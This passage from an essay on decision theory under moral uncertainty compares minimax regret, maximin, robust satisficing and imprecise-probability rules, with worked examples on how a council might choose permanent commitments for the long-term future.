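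A council could leave out theories it doesn't find credible. Manski says the list of possible cases is subjective but should reflect "some reasonable sense of credibility". Excluding theories this way brings credences back in a crude form, because a theory just above the cut-off counts as much as one the council is almost sure of, while one just below it counts for nothing.

### Why minimax regret favours splitting a resource

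In the example, Division allows only equal shares. If a council could set the shares itself, minimax regret with two theories would always favour some split.

Suppose two moral theories recommend different uses for a resource, such as the matter and energy of distant galaxies. The council gives a share x to the first theory's recommended use and the remaining 1 − x to the second's. Under each theory, only the use it recommends has value, in proportion to that use's share. If the first theory is right, giving its use the whole resource would be worth a and the split is worth ax, so the regret is a(1 − x). If the second is right, giving its use the whole resource would be worth b and the split is worth b(1 − x), so the regret is bx.

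As x rises, a(1 − x) falls and bx grows. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

a(1 − x) = bx, so x = a/(a + b)

The largest regret is then ab/(a + b), which is lower than both a and b. If a is 90 and b is 30, the first theory gets three quarters of the resource and the largest regret is 22.5. The largest regret would be 30 if the first theory got everything and 90 if the second did.

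Maximin reverses these shares. To make the lower score as high as possible, the council sets ax equal to b(1 − x), which gives the first theory b/(a + b), or one quarter. The theory with more at stake gets the smaller share because a smaller share is enough to give it the same score.

The algebra comes from Manski, with moral theories in place of factual possibilities. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole population lives or the whole population dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski says one can reasonably argue for either policy. Minimax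 regret favours the half-and-half split because it halves the largest possible regret.

In the general version, a planner gives treatment B to a fraction M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)) of the population, where M(B) is the most by which B could turn out better than A, and M(A) is the most by which A could turn out better than B. Manski's explanation is that giving everyone one treatment is the best policy in some cases and the worst in the rest, while a split is in between in all of them. Maximin often gives a different answer. If both treatments could do their worst at the same time, a maximin planner gives everyone the treatment with the better worst case. But according to *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, investors who face high uncertainty about every asset come close to maximising their lowest expected return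 by splitting their money evenly, with doing nothing counted as just one of the assets.

Part of Manski's case for diversifying is that the split can be adjusted as results come in, which is impossible when the split is permanent. In an example about schools, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the existing curriculum, and the average under a new one could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The minimax-regret formula initially assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 per cent, of pupils to the new curriculum. As results come in, that share rises each year until it reaches 100 per cent. A split between moral theories produces no such results, and nobody could act on them if the split were permanent.

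A split also works only if each part's effects stay within that part. Manski's counterexample is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet's climate wherever they come from. Suffering-first raises a similar difficulty, since its adherents care about suffering in everyone's share. Suppose that, if suffering-first is right, each unit of the resource that others control does harm h in addition to the good it fails to do. The stake in the formula then rises from b to b + h, and if a, b and h are equal, suffering-first gets two thirds of the resource.

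The formula contains no credences, so a theory with a credence of 0.01 gets half of the resource if its stakes match those of its rival. Philanthropists often instead split their giving among charities in proportion to their credence in the moral theories that recommend each one, a practice Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe. They say that no existing account of moral uncertainty supports it, and they offer one that does, based on bargaining. Splitting by credence, unlike splitting by regret, doesn't require comparing the theories' stakes.

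Adding theories makes splitting less attractive. If n theories have equal stakes, each gets 1/n of the resource and the largest regret is 1 − 1/n of the stake, which is half for two theories, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. A theory with low stakes may get nothing. With stakes of 100, 100 and 10, minimax regret gives half to each of the two larger theories, because any share for the third would push the largest regret above 50.

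Diminishing returns help a great deal. Suppose value rises with the square root of the share, so that the first galaxies matter much more than the last. Two theories with stakes of 100 each then get 71 points from half of the resource, and the largest regret falls from 50 to 29. For three theories it falls from 67 to 42. With stakes of 90 and 30, the first theory's share hardly moves, from 75 to 71 per cent, but the largest regret drops from 22.5 to 14. (Manski proves a related result: a planner facing this kind of uncertainty still splits if social welfare rises with average welfare at a diminishing rate.)

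Theories may differ in how quickly their returns diminish. Total welfare plausibly has no diminishing returns, because twice as many galaxies could hold twice as many happy beings, whereas people can govern themselves on a modest amount of territory. If both theories have stakes of 100, but value is proportional to resources under total welfare and to the square root of resources under self-government, minimax regret gives total welfare 62 per cent of the resources because it is harder to satisfy, and the largest regret is 38.

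This affects the choice among the original four options. Only 33 of the 50 points that Division scores under each view come from that view's own third. Under the square-root rule, that third alone would earn about 58 points. Division's largest regret would then be at most 37, below Short list's 40, so a council using minimax regret would divide everything permanently. This does not show that the three camps would accept such a division.

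### Climate policy under disputed discount rates

The closest real application of minimax regret to an ethical dispute is in climate economics. Economists weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against later damage using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future losses count for less than present ones. In a standard formula by Frank Ramsey, this rate equals ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because they live later, and η measures how much less an extra unit of consumption matters to richer people. Evidence can help estimate g, but choosing ρ and η requires ethical judgement. Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.001 in 2006 and concluded that governments should cut emissions fast. William Nordhaus set ρ at 0.03 in 2007 and favoured slower, more modest cuts.

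DeCanio and colleagues combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 0.01 to 0.07, and treated each of the 42 combinations as possibly right. For each one, they worked out the path of emission cuts that would minimise the total cost of cuts and damage if that combination were correct. They added a policy of no cuts, making 43 policies, and calculated the regret of every policy under every combination. Their planner fixes the whole path at the start and never revises it, which makes the exercise unusually close to a permanent commitment.

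The policy with the smallest maximum regret was designed for a discount rate of 0.02 under all nine sets of assumptions about the cost of emissions cuts and the damage from warming, although the climate model it was designed for varied. Even if the most sensitive climate model was right, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C above the 1900–10 level in seven of the nine cases. The two exceptions, at 2.2°C and 2.7°C, were among the three cases with the most expensive cuts.

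A low rate wins because setting the rate too high can lead to much more regret than setting it too low. Under the middle assumptions, a policy designed for a rate of 0.07 and the same climate model as the winning policy has a regret of 5.13 on the study's scale if the right rate is 0.01 and the most sensitive climate model is correct. The equivalent policy for 0.01 never has a regret above 0.51. The maximum regret is 0.27 for the winning policy and 44.2 for making no cuts.

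This is also a milder form of the problem of units. People who give the distant future the most weight have the most at stake, so their view has the most influence on the result. The planner's problem has no solution at a discount rate of zero, so the study used 0.01 as an approximation. Adding rates between 0 and 0.01 would probably have lowered the answer further. Discount rates are also an easy case, because everyone in the dispute is valuing the same costs and damages and differs only over how much they count at different times, whereas total welfare and self-government have much less in common.

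The authors see the rule as a way to build consensus, because people with incompatible values can each assess a policy from their own position. They compare this with John Rawls's idea of choosing social rules without knowing one's own place in society, though Rawls favoured maximin. *Credible Climate Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski 2026) restates the case and extends it to uncertainty about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. Manski argues that minimax regret lets planners do without probabilities while avoiding the "extreme conservatism" of maximin. He concedes that the 2022 model was simple, that emissions without any policy are highly uncertain, and that measuring welfare by world output ignores its distribution among people. The last limitation is the most serious for moral uncertainty, because it excludes every view on which it matters who gains and who loses.

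### Irreversible losses

Economists have also applied worst-case reasoning to the extinction of species. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for conservation, and Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, developed it using game theory. Extinction permanently reduces the stock of resources that later people might need, and nobody knows how much the loss will cost. Bishop's standard is to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. He says that what counts as unacceptable depends on how society wants to distribute costs and benefits between generations.

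The original justification for the safe minimum standard was that preservation minimises the largest possible loss in a game against nature. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, withdrew it. They found that two equally plausible games describe the decision, and the same rule selects preservation in one and extinction in the other. They concluded that the standard is intuitively appealing but game theory can't justify it.

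For example, suppose that preserving a species costs 10 and that a disease causes a loss of 100 unless the species provides a cure. If the species certainly holds the cure but the disease may never arrive, the largest possible loss is 10 with preservation and 100 with extinction, so minimising the largest loss favours preservation. If instead the disease is certain but the species may not hold a cure, the largest possible loss with preservation is 110, because people might pay for it and still suffer the disease. The loss with extinction is 100, so the same rule now favours extinction.

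Minimax regret avoids this reversal. In both versions, the largest regret from preserving the species is 10, the amount people might waste, and the largest regret from letting it die out is 90. Ready and Bishop's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to maximin, which is the same rule as minimising the largest loss, than to minimax regret.

The choice between Short list and No commitment resembles the decision about the species, because the prohibitions protect against a large loss in exchange for a small one. When only these two options are compared, the largest regret is 10 for Short list and 35 for No commitment. Changing the units can't reverse this result, because No commitment has the larger maximum regret under each view: 30 against 10 under total welfare, 35 against 5 under suffering-first, and 25 against 10 under self-government.

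## Robust satisficing

Under minimax regret and maximin, one bad case can settle the whole choice. A council that uses robust satisficing counts cases instead. It chooses a threshold, the score at which an outcome counts as good enough, and picks the option that reaches the threshold in the largest share of cases. The course notes *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (CEVE 421/521) give the share for an option a as

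D(a) = (number of cases s in which U(a, s) ≥ τ) / (total number of cases)

where U(a, s) is the option's score in case s and τ is the threshold.

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) illustrates the idea with a seventeen-year-old who has offers from half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the student is guessing how good each biology department is, how much biology will matter to them later, and how life at the college will feel. Nobody can put a meaningful probability on getting along with a roommate. Schwartz and colleagues suggest looking for the college that would still be satisfactory if many of these guesses were wrong. Because their argument rests on the limits of the available information rather than of human brains, it would also apply to a civilisation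 whose AI could calculate anything but had little evidence about which moral theory is right.

### Other meanings of satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for a way of searching. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound, looks at apples one at a time, and buys the first that qualifies. This saves effort, which is sensible when little is at stake, but the paper points out that buying a satisfactory apple orchard in a few seconds is not obviously better than buying a better one in a few hours. A council that uses robust satisficing, by contrast, has all the options in front of it and compares them.

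The philosopher Michael Slote holds that satisficing permits people to do less than the best. Someone may sell a house for a large sum even if they could easily get more and would like to have it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), one of the few philosophical studies of robust satisficing, considers whether it also permits this. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust satisficing can be a necessary condition for a good choice without being a sufficient one. In the example, a badly designed Division that scored 45 everywhere would reach a threshold of 40 as often as the real one, which scores 50. The council can still reject an option that is worse than another in every case, and it can break ties on other grounds.

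They also point out that nobody has observed the long-run effects of decisions made this way, so the rule has to be justified by argument rather than by its track record, especially when the commitment is permanent.

### Starr's domain criterion

In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, an ancestor of robust satisficing. When choosers have no idea how likely each case is, they consider every possible assignment of probabilities, weight the assignments equally, and pick the option that has the highest expected value under the most assignments. Starr thought this safer than treating all cases as equally likely, because that approach depends too much on one assignment.

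A simplified version of Starr's criterion keeps the council's credences equal and varies only p, the chance of good deliberation. In the example, Division has the highest expected score over 17 per cent of the range of p, Short list over 61 per cent and No commitment over 22 per cent, so this version picks Short list.

According to Mogensen and Thorstad, *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) presents robust satisficing as inspired by Starr. Starr counted the assignments under which an option is best, whereas a robust satisficer counts the circumstances in which it is good enough. Some engineers, including the course notes' writers, now call the threshold version the domain criterion, which can mislead readers.

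### How the threshold changes the choice

The table shows how many of the example's six cases each option passes under each of five standards. The last column gives the openness index of the winner or winners.

| Standard | Welfare order | Division | Short list | No commitment | Openness of winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of at least 40 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 or 0.80 |
| Score of at least 50 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
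| Score of at least 60 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 or 1.00 |
| Score of at least 85 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Regret of at most 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.80 |

The council divides everything permanently if the threshold is 50. At 51, Division fails in every case, and the council chooses between a few prohibitions and no commitment at all. The choice of threshold therefore largely determines how much later people can still decide, although it looks like a judgement about quality rather than freedom.

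A demanding threshold also makes the council take bigger risks. Under suffering-first and self-government, a council that insists on 85 can reach it only if deliberation goes well, and No commitment is the only option that reaches 85 in both of those cases. People who raise the threshold out of caution may therefore choose the option with the worst possible result.

The count doesn't reflect how badly an option fails. At a threshold of 60, Short list and No commitment tie. Both fail in the three cases where deliberation goes badly, but Short list scores 50, 40 and 40 in those cases, while No commitment scores 20, 5 and 15. A council that broke the tie by comparing the options' lowest scores would choose Short list, and one that used the openness index would choose No commitment. At a threshold of 40, a council would choose Division if it broke the tie by lowest score and Short list if it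 used the openness index.

Short list never wins outright under any single fixed threshold. It does win if good enough means a regret of at most 10, but its regret is exactly 10 in four of the five cases it passes. If the council allowed a regret of at most 9, Short list would pass only one case and No commitment would win with three. Planners have met the same problem with real projects. McPhail, Maier and colleagues note in *Robustness Metrics* that different measures of robustness can rank the same options differently.

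### Approval voting and fixed thresholds

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to elections to explain why robust satisficing counts the cases in which an option is good enough, rather than those in which it is best. They treat each probability assignment as a voter and each option as a candidate. Starr's criterion works like plurality voting, in which people vote only for their favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which they vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

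Plurality voting suffers from vote-splitting. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies, and 40 per cent want only the tax. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the split would do little harm.

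The same thing can happen to a list of permanent commitments. Suppose lawyers write three slightly different drafts of Short list, each best over a third of the range of p that the original covered. Each draft covers about 20 per cent of the full range of p, so Starr's criterion picks No commitment, with 22 per cent. Since anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like, Mogensen and Thorstad see this as a strong reason to prefer robust satisficing.

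Their argument works only if what counts as acceptable stays the same when the list of options changes. Planners who follow RAND's methods usually define "good enough" by regret, which depends on the list. Suppose someone adds the suffering-minimising order and a self-governing order that scores 96 under its own view and 10 under the other two. Short list then has a regret of 10 or less in only two cases, down from five, and No commitment wins with three. If "good enough" meant a fixed minimum score, adding options would not change the counts for the existing ones.

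The RAND researchers prefer to measure regret because leaders want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding vote-splitting matters much more. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, whatever else was possible. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and people discovered that nothing could have prevented it, they would still call it a catastrophe, even though the regret would be zero.

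This argument leaves out a drawback of using a fixed threshold. When no option reaches the threshold in a case, that case doesn't affect the comparison, however much the options' scores differ. At a threshold of 60, this happens in the two cases where deliberation goes badly and either suffering-first or self-government is right, even though Short list scores 35 points more than No commitment in one and 25 more in the other. If the council mainly wants to avoid catastrophe, it should set the threshold at the score below which an outcome is catastrophic, rather than at the score of a future it would be pleased with.

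Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that showing approval voting to be better than plurality voting doesn't show that it is the best method. Some voting methods need no threshold. For example, the council could compare the options in pairs and count the cases in which each one scores higher. Short list beats Division in three cases to two, with one tie, beats Welfare order by four to two, and ties with No commitment at three each. Every other option loses to at least one other. Pairwise comparison therefore favours Short list, but like the threshold count, it doesn't reflect how much better one option is than another.

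### Whether counting cases hides probabilities

Counting six cases equally gives the same answer as assigning each a probability of one sixth and maximising the chance of a good enough result. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their own index was equivalent to treating all the possibilities as equally likely and giving acceptable end states a value of 1 and the rest a value of 0. In the example, equal counting amounts to a credence of one third in each view and a p of 0.5. But a council turns to robust satisficing because it doesn't trust such numbers. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to evade when the cases are possible states of the world.

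They are more hopeful when the chooser counts probability assignments instead. Suppose the council again gives each view a credence of one third and asks for which values of p an option's expected score is at least 60. Short list meets this threshold across 57 per cent of the range and No commitment across 39 per cent, which breaks the tie in favour of Short list. Division and Welfare order never meet it.

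Another form of the objection still applies, because the council seems to be treating every value of p as equally likely. Leonard Savage pointed out that probabilities about probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the council should set p at 0.5.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this collapse happens only if one of the values is the right one. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when evidence is poor, the correct state of mind is imprecise. On this view, no single value is correct, so the share of the range that supports an option is more like the size of a committee majority than a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. They also note that planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a right answer.

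### Moral theories as voters

RAND defines a robust strategy as one that performs well across different futures and different ways of valuing outcomes. For simplicity, Mogensen and Thorstad set aside the different ways of valuing outcomes, so applying their arguments to rival moral theories goes beyond what they claim.

The defence against vote-splitting carries over as long as more than one option can be acceptable under each theory, which isn't guaranteed. Standard utilitarianism, for example, counts anything less than the best available outcome as wrong. If the council counts only the best option as acceptable under each theory, approval voting becomes plurality voting.

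The argument about catastrophe easily applies here too. If suffering-first is right, vast suffering would be a disaster even if no available option could have prevented it.

The reply about hidden probabilities does not carry over to a council that is unsure which theory is right. On the usual view, at most one of the rival theories is correct, so they are more like possible states of the world than like the credence assignments that make up an imprecise state of mind. Counting each theory once then looks very much like giving them equal credence. The council could instead count assignments of credence across the theories, but it would need a common unit to work out an option's expected score under each assignment.

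The difficulty mostly disappears for three camps that disagree. The votes then represent people, and the camps can justify equal weights by their equal size or by a political principle, without anyone having to believe that the three theories are equally likely to be true.

### A separate threshold for each theory

Robust satisficing doesn't require a common unit, which is a large advantage when moral theories disagree. The council only needs to know whether an outcome is good enough under each theory, and it can set a different threshold for each. Doubling every score under total welfare made a council using minimax regret switch to Welfare order. Under robust satisficing, the threshold for total welfare would double too, so the same options would pass. The method even works for a theory that only ranks outcomes, because the council can set the threshold at a point in the ranking.

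Suppose the threshold is 80 under total welfare, because its adherents expect a great deal from an advanced civilisation, and 40 under each of the other views, because their adherents mainly want to avoid disaster. Short list now meets the threshold in five cases, Division in four, No commitment in three and Welfare order in two. Short list therefore wins outright, which it could not do under any single threshold applied to every view.

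Planners already work this way. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of a draft plan for reservoirs on the Colorado River, judges each alternative by how well it meets separate goals for separate resources across a broad range of river flows. For Lake Powell, the Bureau reports the percentage of futures in which the water stays above 3,500 feet. For the final plan, modellers tested each alternative on 400 simulated sequences of river flow (RiverWare, 2026). Planners can count how often the lake stays high enough without deciding how many feet of water are worth one unit of some other resource.

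Separate thresholds also limit each theory's influence. A theory affects only its own share of the cases, however high its stakes, so astronomical stakes can't make one theory decisive as they can under expected value.

However, the rule still treats theories as comparable in one respect, since it gives a move from unacceptable to acceptable the same weight under all of them. Baker's objection to normalisation applies here too, because being acceptable under Peter Singer's demanding ethics would count for no more than being acceptable under Dudeism.

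### Who sets the thresholds and counts the theories

The rule doesn't determine where to set the thresholds. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that one person may find it fairly easy to decide what would satisfy them, but the members of a group may disagree about how much of each good is enough, or even about which goods matter.

If the camps set their own thresholds, they also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose all three start at 40, so that Division and Short list tie at six cases each. The adherents of self-government, who prefer Short list as long as good deliberation is reasonably likely, then say they will accept nothing below 60. Division now fails both cases under their view and Short list fails only one, so Short list wins five to four. Mogensen and Thorstad leave strategic voting out of their analysis because probability assignments can't act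 strategically, but that reason doesn't apply to people who speak for moral theories.

The count also depends on how finely people divide the theories. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three accounts of wellbeing. It may consist in good experiences, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. Suppose the council treats these as three versions of total welfare, each with the original scores, and sets the threshold at 60. Of the ten cases that result, Welfare order passes six, while Short list and No commitment pass five each. Splitting total welfare therefore leads the council to fix the welfare-maximising order everywhere, whereas under My Favourite Theory it had the opposite effect.

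Splitting a theory doesn't always help it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the three accounts to recommend very different things once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings. An order that filled the world with blissful machines might be excellent if only experiences matter and nearly worthless on the other two accounts. Welfare order might then pass in only two of the ten cases.

Dividing the futures more finely can also change the result. If the council distinguishes three ways deliberation could go badly and gives each the original bad-case scores, there are twelve cases. Welfare order meets a threshold of 60 in four of them, while Short list and No commitment each meet it in three.

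The obvious remedy is to weight each case by its probability, so that three versions of a theory together get the same weight as the undivided theory. The council would then maximise the probability of a good enough outcome. Splitting theories or cases would no longer change the ranking of options, but the council would need the credences and probabilities it had hoped to do without.

A longer list of moral theories might still be useful, since the right one may not be on it. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a possible argument that options which do acceptably in many known scenarios are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, though they aren't sure they endorse it. Similarly, a commitment acceptable under many different moral theories would be more likely to be acceptable under one that nobody has thought of. This is plausible if the known theories differ from each other, but including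 three versions of total welfare would add little.

### If the best futures are a narrow target

Aiming for good enough could be a terrible mistake if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, the best futures are vastly better than merely good ones. They call a future mostly great if it has at least 50 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and near-best if it has at least 90 per cent. They define these percentages using gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best one and extinction.

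They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they please, nature flourishes and there is very little suffering. Many people would call that good enough. However, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

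A single flaw can also make a future fall short. In a simple model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. The flaw could be something the inhabitants never notice, such as a mistaken view of what makes a digital mind's life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best one.

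If they are right, a council that takes common-sense utopia as its threshold treats a tiny fraction of the possible value as a complete success, and a permanent commitment would prevent anyone from making up the difference later. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem in the example. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 100. With a threshold of 50, Division passes all six cases. With a threshold of 90, Welfare order and No commitment tie at two cases each, so the council can't tell whether to fix everything or nothing.

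A reply in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against judging a future barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. Even our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve no more than that. Gambling such a world away for a small chance of something far better would be hard to justify to the people who would have lived in it.

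A better answer to the objection is that some views can be satisfied with far fewer resources than others. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people want common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy, both sides get almost everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving easily satisfied views the small share of resources they need.

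For these views, a threshold marks the point beyond which more resources add very little, so it isn't arbitrary. The council could meet those thresholds first and use the rest for views on which more is always better. This would avoid most of the waste, since total utilitarians would lose only one galaxy out of 20 billion.

How far this helps depends on how many views are easily satisfied, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few plausible ones are. A view isn't easily satisfied just because it puts an upper limit on how good the future can be. If it limits the total value of good things and then subtracts the bad things separately, one star system's worth of bad things among 10²² stars could stop the future from being mostly great. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that assign an amount of value to every possible future. Self-government might instead be a requirement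 that people either meet or fail to meet, and they could meet it on one planet.

The compromise also can't satisfy two views that both call for using as many galaxies as possible, but for different purposes. Unless the same galaxies can serve both purposes at once, at least one purpose will get no more than half of them.

Suffering-first is even harder to satisfy by dividing up galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that groups could extort resources by threatening to create whatever their rivals most want to prevent. If such groups spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out their worst threats, and bad things counted 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than extinction. Giving adherents of suffering-first more territory wouldn't make that future good enough for them, because they would need a prohibition that held everywhere.

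## Decision rules for imprecise probabilities

A council that can't settle on one probability assignment can use a credal set, which contains every assignment that the evidence does not rule out. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, assumes that this set is closed and convex, so it includes its boundaries and every weighted average of its members. A set with one member is equivalent to ordinary probabilities, and a set of all possible assignments represents complete ignorance. Each option then has a range of expected scores, so the council needs a rule for comparing ranges.

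Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. This evidence is too unspecific to support a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't help. Many philosophers think imprecise credences are the right response to such evidence, though Elga rejects them.

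The evidence about moral theories is at least as unspecific, since nobody can check them against past results. A council might be confident that its credence in suffering-first should be between 5 and 80 per cent, but find any exact figure in that range arbitrary. With a credal set, it can leave the figure open and still record that self-government is more likely to be right than suffering-first, without saying by how much. The same set can also cover uncertainty about facts, such as p, the chance that later deliberation goes well.

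The scores, or utilities, can be imprecise too. *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, a paper on rules for choosing from a list, allows a set of utilities alongside the set of probabilities. This suits a council that doesn't know how many points under one theory equal a point under another.

A credal set represents doubt better than disagreement. If three camps are each certain of their own theory, a convex set built from their opinions has to include every mixture of the three. The same set would represent a council that was completely ignorant about which of the three theories is correct.

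### Four rules

Let M be the credal set and let E(a, P) be the expected score of option a under the assignment P.

- **Lowest-value rule:** choose the option with the highest minimum of E(a, P) across all P in M. Decision theorists call this Γ-maximin. With complete ignorance, it becomes ordinary maximin.
- **Hurwicz mixture:** choose the option with the highest (1 − h) × (lowest expected score) + h × (highest expected score), where h is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the chooser's optimism.
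- **E-admissibility:** permit option a if there is at least one P in M under which no available option has a higher expected score than a.
- **Maximality:** permit option a unless some single rival b has E(b, P) > E(a, P) under every P in M.

The lowest-value rule and the Hurwicz mixture rank the options, so they pick a winner unless there is a tie. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi developed, and maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, only divide the options into permitted and forbidden. Troffaes proves that maximality permits everything that E-admissibility permits. If the council has already discarded options that a rival matches in every case and beats in at least one, maximality also permits whatever the lowest-value rule picks, but E-admissibility may forbid it.

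### The rules on the example table

Suppose the council has a credence of one third in each view and can say only that p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The invented scores then give these ranges:

| Option | Lowest expected score | Highest expected score | Values of p for which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 46.7 | 46.7 | none |
| Division | 50 | 50 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Short list | 47.2 | 77.8 | 0.17 to 0.78 |
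| No commitment | 21.0 | 82.3 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

The lowest-value rule picks Division, which is 2.8 points ahead of Short list at the pessimistic end of the range and 27.8 points behind at the optimistic end. If the council can raise the lower bound on p from 0.1 to 0.2, Short list's lowest score becomes 51 and the rule picks Short list instead. The choice to divide everything permanently therefore depends on whether the council can rule out values of p between 0.1 and about 0.17, and evidence that precise is hard to imagine.

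The lowest-value rule also favours permanence itself. Division has a single expected score because later people can't change the result. A council that dislikes imprecision can always reduce it by taking decisions away from its successors.

Under the Hurwicz mixture, the council picks Division if h is below 0.09, Short list if h is between 0.09 and 0.85, and No commitment if h is above 0.85. None of the options does worse as p rises, so choosing h here is the same as choosing a single p equal to 0.1 + 0.8h, and the council can't justify either choice.

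E-admissibility permits Division, Short list and No commitment, since each is best for some p in the range. It forbids Welfare order, which is always 3.3 points behind Division. Maximality permits and forbids the same options. The permitted options have openness indices of 0.25, 0.80 and 1.00, so both rules would allow the council to divide everything forever or to fix nothing.

The next table shows what happens if the council learns a little more about p, or becomes less sure about morality. In the last column, its credence in total welfare can be anything from one third to 0.6, with the rest split equally between the other two views.

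| Rule | p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p from 0.2 to 0.9 | p from 0.1 to 0.9, total welfare up to 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest value | Division | Short list | Division |
| Hurwicz, h = 0.5 | Short list | Short list | Short list |
| E-admissibility | Division, Short list, No commitment | Short list, No commitment | all four |
| Maximality | Division, Short list, No commitment | Short list, No commitment | all four |

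No option is ruled out in the last column. Welfare order narrowly beats Short list when the credence in total welfare is 0.6 and p is 0.5, and one such assignment is enough to keep it. If p may be as low as 0.1, a credence of 0.39 is enough to make Welfare order best. An imprecise exchange rate has the same effect. With equal credences and p at 0.1, Welfare order is best once a point under total welfare is worth more than 1.25 points under the other views.

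Troffaes points out that E-admissibility and maximality share an attractive property, which is that the list of permitted options can shrink but never grow as beliefs become more definite. The lowest-value rule usually returns one answer no matter how little the chooser knows. This is convenient but hides how little support that answer has.

These calculations assume, as Troffaes does, that p is the same whichever option the council chooses. Real commitments would probably violate this assumption. If a few prohibitions prevented coups, for example, they would make good deliberation more likely, and Short list should be assigned a higher range of p than No commitment.

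### Whether the rules permit compromise

E-admissibility and maximality agree on the example table, but they disagree about some compromises. Suppose theories A and B each have an ideal order. Order A scores 10 under theory A and 0 under theory B, order B scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 under both. The council's credence c in theory A could be anything from 0 to 1. The expected scores are 10c for order A, 10(1 − c) for order B and 4 for the compromise.

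Order A beats the compromise whenever c is above 0.4, and order B beats it whenever c is below 0.6. The compromise is therefore never best, so E-admissibility forbids it. But neither order beats it for every c, so maximality permits it. The lowest-value rule selects the compromise because its lowest score is 4, while each order's is 0. The Hurwicz mixture also selects it if h is below 0.4. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, use the same case with scores a tenth as large and a credence between 0.25 and 0.75. E-admissibility, maximality and the lowest-value rule each give the same verdict there as here.

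The argument for forbidding the compromise is that the council could instead toss a coin between the two orders. The toss has an expected score of 5 whatever c is, because 0.5 × 10c + 0.5 × 10(1 − c) = 5. It therefore beats the compromise under every member of the set, so maximality also forbids the compromise if lotteries are options. Troffaes regards E-admissibility's immunity to this argument as an advantage.

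This is more persuasive for bets than for permanent commitments, where one theory gets nothing forever after the toss. Anyone who prefers the compromise has to say that the scores omit something, perhaps fairness or a reluctance to gamble on anything that can't be undone, and they plausibly do.

A better compromise would pass E-admissibility. If half of the galaxies produced half of the value under each theory, an equal split would score 5 under both theories and tie with both orders when c is 0.5. With n theories, where each theory's own order scores 10 under it and the other orders score 0, a compromise needs to score at least 10/n under each theory to pass.

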